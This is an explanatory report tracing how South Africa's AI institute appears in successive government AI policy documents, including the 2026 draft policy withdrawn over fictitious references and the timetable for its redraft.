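The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies reports its work on AI in a single row of the performance tables in its 2024/25 annual report. The row has the title "National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Plan approved", and its entries change from year to year:

| Financial year | What the department reported |
|---|---|
| 2022/23 | It coordinated the institute's establishment, launched it with the two universities and developed an AI strategy |
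| 2023/24 | It developed and approved the National AI Plan |
| 2024/25 | It developed the draft National AI Policy |

The department seems to have treated the launch as one year's step towards an AI policy and then moved on to the next. The row has no entry for the institute after 2022/23 and no measure of what the hubs do, which may be one reason figures on the institute's results are so hard to find. But the row has room for only about one target a year, so the institute's absence from later entries does not show that the department lost interest.

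The institute was launched before the national policy that might have guided its work. More than two years after the launch, the International Science Council (2025) still listed the need for a comprehensive national AI strategy as a key challenge for South Africa.

The process was less orderly than the row suggests. The department recorded the plan as approved by 31 March 2024, but presented it to the public as a draft five days later. Elsewhere in the same report, it listed the approval of a "National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategic Implementation Plan" among its achievements for 2024/25. This could be a second plan or the same plan counted twice.

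### The National AI Plan

Mondli Gungubele, then the minister, convened a summit on 5 April 2024 to present the draft plan. AI Expo Africa's *National AI Summit to share the contents of draft National AI Plan* places the event at the institute's UJ hub. The department hosted the summit, and the hub may have only provided the venue.

The draft AI strategy, dated October 2023, was already six months old and drew mixed reactions, Mzekandaba (2024) reported in *South Africa’s draft AI strategy needs more work, say pundits*. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Africa Information Technology Country launches draft National AI Strategy*, the plan was meant to guide the country's AI development step by step and to shape later laws.

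Engineering News (2024) lists "capacitating" the institute among the government's aims in the document, along with training people, developing local AI systems and working more closely with universities and industry. South African officials use the word for giving an organisation the staff, skills and money it needs. The aim suggests that, less than a year after the institute's launch, the department thought it lacked some of these. The aim does not commit the government to act or spend, and no sum for it has turned up.

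The department intended to collect comments on the plan and then take it to Cabinet, according to AI Expo Africa. No later version has been found. The department published a different document four months after the summit.

### The Policy Framework of 2024

The *South Africa National Artificial Intelligence Policy Framework* (2024), by the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies, briefly outlines twelve "strategic pillars" for a later policy, such as skills, research and data protection. It does not name the institute or any of its hubs. Under research, the department wrote that the country should "establish dedicated AI research centres", although the institute it had founded already had four hubs.

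The omission matters less than it might seem, because the department did not assign work to any other research body in the framework either, and it called the document a first step. The framework's reference list includes the presidential commission's report, which recommended an AI institute. Still, "expand" would have been a more natural word than "establish" if the drafters had been thinking of the hubs.

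The department planned to finish formal consultations on the framework by the end of September 2024, according to TechCentral. In early 2025, one of its officials, Dumisani Sondlo, suggested a much smaller role for the institute than its founders had in mind. He said that it and the presidential commission could help spread awareness of developments in AI, ITWeb reported.

### The Draft National AI Policy of 2026

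The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies wrote far more about the institute in the full draft policy, which it published for comment on 10 April 2026. The main passage, headed "Master AI Institute", is under education and training. There the department proposed to "review the mandate of the Artificial Institute of South Africa", omitting the word "Intelligence". It also wanted the institute to have enough money and capacity to lead the spread of skills, entrepreneurship, applied research and innovation. This work would build on the existing hubs and be available across the country and online.

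It is unclear whether the drafters meant the "Master AI Institute" to be a new name for the existing institute, a central body above the hubs or a separate organisation. Three pages earlier, they wrote of "instituting a master institute", which sounds like something new. If they meant a central body, this would be the closest any of the policy documents comes to giving the institute a single leadership. They did not mention a director or a board, though, or say what was wrong with the current mandate.

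The same passage calls for training in "creative AI, big data analytics, blockchain, and cybersecurity". The presidential commission proposed these subjects in 2020, so the drafters may have been reusing its proposal rather than responding to the hubs' work since then.

The draft includes no funding figure for the institute. The department planned to design the new institutions and secure funding for them in 2026/27, so new money was unlikely to reach the hubs before then even if everything had gone to plan.

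A passage on international cooperation also lists all four hubs and says they are expected to support innovation in farming, healthcare, finance and defence, but it sets them no targets.

The institute is missing from the draft's list of seven organisations with defined roles in AI. The department assigned research funding to the science ministry, applied research to the Council for Scientific and Industrial Research (CSIR) and commercialisation support to the Technology Innovation Agency. These tasks overlap heavily with the work the founders intended for the institute. The list's main focus on regulation, which was never the institute's job, does not explain the omission, because the list also includes these three research and innovation bodies.

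The department also proposed seven new bodies, including a national AI office, an ethics board, a regulator and a National AI Safety Institute, which would have been separate from the AI institute. It wanted the national AI office to be the "nerve-centre" of AI implementation, almost the same phrase Maluleke had once used for the AI institute.

There is little sign that the institute helped shape the draft. The department said it had received 32 submissions on the framework, and the reference list includes 28 of them. These include submissions from Microsoft, Huawei, the City of Cape Town and the separate Centre for AI Research, but none from the institute, UJ or TUT. One of the four unlisted submissions could be theirs, and the hubs' staff could also have contributed in meetings.

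### Kurien and the network of experts

At least one hub head apparently had a part in drafting the national AI policy. Mkize wrote in August 2025 that Anish Kurien, acting director of the TUT hub, had been "instrumental in the discussions" on the draft. This is the only direct evidence found linking a hub head to the drafting, and it comes from Kurien's own university. Mkize did not say which discussions these were or what Kurien had contributed.

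Kurien also spoke at the August 2025 forum on the National AI Network of Experts, whose members were to write plans for applying the policy in each sector of the economy. Kurien discussed how universities could help the government turn research into policy and services, and Markus, from the CUT hub, discussed adapting university courses and outreach. The hubs were two of many participants, which also included Microsoft, Meta, the CSIR and local government.

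The network seems to have made little progress. The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies said in its statement on the forum that the event closed with an appeal for everyone to stay involved. No membership list, later meeting or sector plan has turned up. In the draft policy eight months later, the department said it would set up "sector-specific working groups" to write much the same plans, and it did not mention the network. The department may have renamed the idea or dropped it. Either way, the experts would now have no approved policy to work from.

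### The withdrawal

About two weeks after the department published the draft, the news outlet News24 reported that several of the academic journals cited in it were fictitious. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) put the share of fictitious academic references at at least 10%. The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 26 April. He said the failure was "not a mere technical issue" and had damaged the draft's credibility, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026).

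Formally withdrawing the draft policy took another seven weeks. SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) reports that Ntshavheni, now Minister in the Presidency, announced Cabinet's approval of the withdrawal on 5 June. ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026) dates Malatsi's notice in the Government Gazette to 12 June, two days after the deadline for public comments.

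No source found connects the institute with the false references, but when Malatsi withdrew the draft "in its entirety", the institute lost the proposal to review its mandate and fund it. The 2024 framework, which does not mention the institute, is now the government's most recent published text on AI policy that has not been withdrawn.

### The Rosman panel and Parliament

Malatsi then appointed an advisory panel, led by Benjamin Rosman of Wits University, to help with a new draft. Wits University's *Professor Benjamin Rosman leads South Africa’s AI policy panel* names six other members: Vukosi Marivate, Tshepo Feela, Jabu Mtsweni, Alison Gillwald, Lufuno Tshikalange and Heather Irvine. Gillwald, of the policy research group Research ICT Africa, had also spoken at the 2025 forum.

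Nobody on the panel is known to come from the AI institute. Wits University does not link any of the members to it, and none of the institute's known hub heads or coordinators is on the panel. Rosman said the panel had to consider what "institutional capacity" the country needs to govern and use AI. That could well include the institute, though Rosman did not mention it.

The department's leaders explained themselves to Parliament's communications committee on 26 May. ITWeb reported that MPs were unhappy with the presentation because they thought it covered the remedies but not what had gone wrong. They asked how Malatsi had chosen the panel, what it would cost and why he had preferred six people to a wider meeting of interested groups. They also worried that two suspended officials might be taking the blame for the department's poor oversight.

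Malatsi replied that the members would work without pay and that the department would cover only costs such as transport and venues. He said he had looked for a mix of skills in research, governance, technology and cybersecurity, and that the department would still consult other people. The institute could therefore contribute without a seat on the panel.

Malatsi accepted some of the blame for the references. He admitted that his office had not checked each one and that the department had no system for detecting undisclosed use of AI. Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, the director-general, said that officials had used ChatGPT to edit the document. She also said that the suspensions did not imply guilt and that the investigation was still under way. The answers about the panel were fairly convincing, but the MPs had good reason to complain about the other answers because the department still could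 not fully explain what had happened.

### The timetable as of December 2026

The new draft is running late:

- **May 2026:** The department aimed to open a new draft for comment in January 2027 and finish the policy within the financial year, which ends on 31 March.
- **September:** Malatsi said that the new draft would be ready by March, according to Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*. Whitehead (2026), in *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*, described this as a delay.
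- **October:** The draft was due before Cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only after that, and the drafting team was working towards a deadline of 30 November, as van Rooyen (2026), in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*, reported. The department will not publish the text until Cabinet approves it for comment, according to Whitehead (2026), in *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says*.
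- **November:** Officials told the parliamentary committee that they had no mandate to brief it on the new draft, while MPs considered a separate AI law, according to Whitehead (2026), in *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*.

No report found so far confirms that the team met its November deadline. On 1 December, the opinion piece *South Africa's AI policy reset is a chance to build the rules* (Whitehead, 2026) still described the reset as an opportunity.

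If Cabinet approves the draft in March 2027 and the public again has 60 days to comment, comments would close in about June, a year later than in the original round. The department would then have to revise the text and take it back to Cabinet, so the institute is unlikely to get a role or money from an adopted AI policy before the second half of 2027. Until Cabinet releases the new draft, the public cannot know whether the panel has kept the proposal to review and fund the institute.
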